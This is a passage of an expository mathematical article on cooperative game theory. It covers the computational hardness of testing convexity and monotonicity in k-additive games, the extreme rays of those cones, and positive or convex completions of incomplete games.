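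m(12) = K, m(12k) = −d_k, m(12kl) = 2c(kl), m(1k) = m(2k) = d_k,

and let all other coefficients be 0. A link between two members of R contributes −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 times its weight to the sum for players 1 and 2, and a link with only one end in R contributes −1 times its weight. The sum is therefore K minus the weight of the cut between R and the other nodes. The inequalities for all other pairs hold automatically, because d_k is large enough to offset m(12k). The game is thus convex exactly when no cut weighs more than K.

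For example, for a triangle of three links with weight 1, the sum is K if R contains none or all of the nodes, and K − 2 otherwise. The game is convex if K is at least 2. If we instead added up the sizes of all the negative terms, as for 3-additive games, we would require K to be at least 6. This simpler test is always sufficient for convexity, but it can be stricter than necessary when there are positive four-player coefficients.

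Crama (1989), in *Recognition problems for special classes of polynomials in 0-1 variables*, proved that testing convexity is NP-hard for polynomials in general. The reduction starts from the partition problem, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The network construction covers this problem too. If the numbers a_k add up to 2A, let c(kl) = a_k a_l and K = A² − 1, and let a(R) be the sum of the numbers in R. The cut between R and the rest then weighs a(R)(2A − a(R)), which exceeds K only if a(R) = A.

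The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, but the maximum-cut problem is hard even when every link has weight 1. Testing convexity is therefore hard even when the coefficients are small whole numbers. Grabisch and Tiwary also credit Gallo and Simeone with a hardness result for convexity from the same year as Crama's.

A 4-additive game is still easy to test if no coalition of four has a positive coefficient. All the quadratic terms are then non-positive, so finding the smallest sum becomes a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. The positive coefficients 2c(kl) cause the difficulty in the network construction.

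### The general pattern

In September 2026, Grabisch and Tiwary extended this comparison to all k-additive games and all degrees of monotonicity. Apart from the signs of smaller coalitions' coefficients, l-monotonicity depends on the sum of m(L) over all L with A ⊆ L ⊆ A∪R, for every set A of l players. If the game is k-additive, only sets L with at most k − l players outside A contribute to the sum, so it is a polynomial of degree k − l in the variables x_k. The difficulty of testing l-monotonicity depends on this degree.

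| Order of monotonicity | Degree | What one has to check |
|---|---|---|
| l = k | 0 | that no coalition of 2 to k players has a negative coefficient |
| l = k − 1 | 1 | that each m(A) with l players outweighs the negative m(A∪{i}), and that smaller coalitions of two or more have no negative coefficients |
| 2 ≤ l ≤ k − 2 | 2 or more | the minimum of a polynomial that can encode the maximum-cut problem |

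For l = k − 1 they also list all the extreme rays. These are the unanimity games on 2 to k players and, for each coalition K of k players, the game

g_K = Σ u_(K∖{i}) − u_K, with the sum over all i in K.

With k = 3 this is the shared machine game on K, and with k = 4 it is the earlier 3-monotone game in which triples are worth 1 and all four players together are worth 3. As in the four-player example, each negative m(K) determines the weight of g_K in the sum, and what is left of each m(A) becomes the weight of u_A. For ten players and k = 3 there are 285 rays.

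Grabisch and Tiwary also use the list to describe the whole cone by a linear program whose size grows like nᵏ. The program has one non-negative variable for each ray and requires the weighted rays to add up to the game. It isn't needed to test a single game, but it helps when searching the cone, for example for the game that optimizes a linear objective.

Monotone games follow the same pattern if we allow l = 1. A 2-additive game is monotone exactly when each m(i) is at least the sum of the absolute values of the negative coefficients m(ij) of player i's pairs. Grabisch reports that the monotone 2-additive games with v(N) = 1 are the weighted averages of n² games: the unanimity games on one or two players, and for each pair the game uᵢ + uⱼ − uᵢⱼ, which is g_K for K = {i, j}. For 3-additive games the sums are quadratic, so testing monotonicity becomes hard one step earlier than testing convexity.

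For 2 ≤ l ≤ k − 2, no small linear program can describe the cone. Even with any number of auxiliary variables, it takes at least

1.5^(n−l)

inequalities. For convex 4-additive games with 50 players this is about 283 million, while a single such game has at most 251,175 non-zero coefficients. To prove the bound, Grabisch and Tiwary describe each inequality for a fixed set A by a list of zeros and ones, with an entry of 1 for each set of up to k − l players that R contains. The weighted averages of these lists form a polytope, and for k − l = 2, finding the vertex furthest in a given direction is the maximum-cut problem in another form. They show that this polytope is hidden in the dual of the cone, so a small description of the cone would also give one of the polytope.

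The result also explains why nobody has found a good description of the extreme rays in this range. To prove that a 4-additive game is not convex, it is enough to give two players i and j and a set R for which the sum is negative. If we could recognize extreme rays efficiently, convex games would have short proofs of convexity too, because every game in a cone of dimension d is a sum of at most d games on its extreme rays. Grabisch and Tiwary prove that such short proofs cannot exist for all convex 4-additive games unless NP = coNP. Most researchers doubt this equality, which would mean that every yes-or-no problem with quickly checkable proofs for its "yes" answers also has them for its "no" answers.

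The situation is reversed when testing whether a linear inequality holds for all games in the cone. If it holds, there is a short proof, because the inequality is a sum of a limited number of the defining inequalities. Deciding whether it holds is still NP-complete.

### When only some worths are known

It may be impractical to find out what every coalition is worth. When only some worths are known, the game is called incomplete, and one can ask whether any positive or convex game agrees with the known worths. Černý, Bok and colleagues (2020), in *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games*, trace the study of incomplete games to a 1993 paper by Willson.

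The simplest case is the one in which we know only v(N) and the worths of the single players. Černý (2022), in *Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games*, shows that a convex completion exists exactly when

v(N) ≥ Σ v(i), with the sum over all players i.

If no single player has a negative worth, the same condition is enough for a positive completion to exist. One such completion gives N the surplus v(N) − Σ v(i) as its coefficient and gives every other coalition of two or more players the coefficient 0.

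In general, a positive completion is a solution of linear equations with one non-negative unknown for each coalition. *Positivity of Incomplete Cooperative Games Revisited* (Černý, 2025) reduces the number of unknowns. The closure of a coalition T is the set of players who belong to every known coalition that contains T. Two coalitions with the same closure lie inside the same known coalitions, so only the sum of their coefficients matters, and one unknown per closure is enough. If we know only v(N) and the single players' worths, every coalition of two or more players has closure N, so a game with 30 players needs 31 unknowns instead of about a billion. If the numbers of known coalitions and closures grow at most polynomially in n, the test takes polynomial time.

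Suppose that in the three-player family we know that v(N) = 1 and that each pair is worth a, but not what the single players are worth. At a = 0.6 there is a positive completion, in which each single player is worth 0.3, the pairs have coefficient 0 and N has coefficient 0.1. At a = 0.8 there is none, because twice the worth of N minus the total worth of the three pairs is non-negative for every unanimity game, and hence for every positive game, but here it is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. Černý and colleagues used linear programming duality to show that a proof of this kind exists whenever there is no positive completion.

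The unknown worths cannot always all take their lowest values at once. At a = 0.6, each single player's worth can be as low as 0.2 in some positive completion. But if all three players were worth 0.2, each pair would have coefficient 0.2 and N would have coefficient −0.2, so the game would not be positive.

Černý and Grabisch (2023), in *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*, consider a player who knows the worths of only the coalitions they belong to. If this is player 1, the known worths determine the sum m(S) + m(S∪{1}) for every coalition S without player 1, but not the two coefficients separately. The missing worths can be filled in to make the game positive exactly when v(1) and all these sums are non-negative. In the three-player family the sums are a, a and 1 − 2a, so if 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2, player 1 cannot rule out that the game is positive. Whether it is positive depends on the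 missing worths v(2), v(3) and v(23).

Černý and Grabisch, building on earlier work, give a criterion for whether a partially known game has a convex completion when v(N) is known. It uses the known coalitions and all those obtained from them by repeatedly taking unions and intersections. A convex completion exists exactly when the added coalitions can be given worths so that the convexity inequality holds within this collection. The collection may be much smaller than the set of all coalitions, but in the worst case it contains all of them.

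Convex completions are easier to test for in symmetric games. Suppose we know f(s), the worth of a coalition of s players, for some sizes s including n. Averaging any convex completion over all renamings of the players gives a symmetric one, so it is enough to check that the slopes between successive known points, starting from f(0) = 0, never decrease. For example, if there are five players and each pair is worth 1, each triple 3 and the whole group 5, the slopes are 1/2, 2 and 1, so no convex completion exists. Assigning 0 to single players and 3 to groups of four still gives a superadditive completion.
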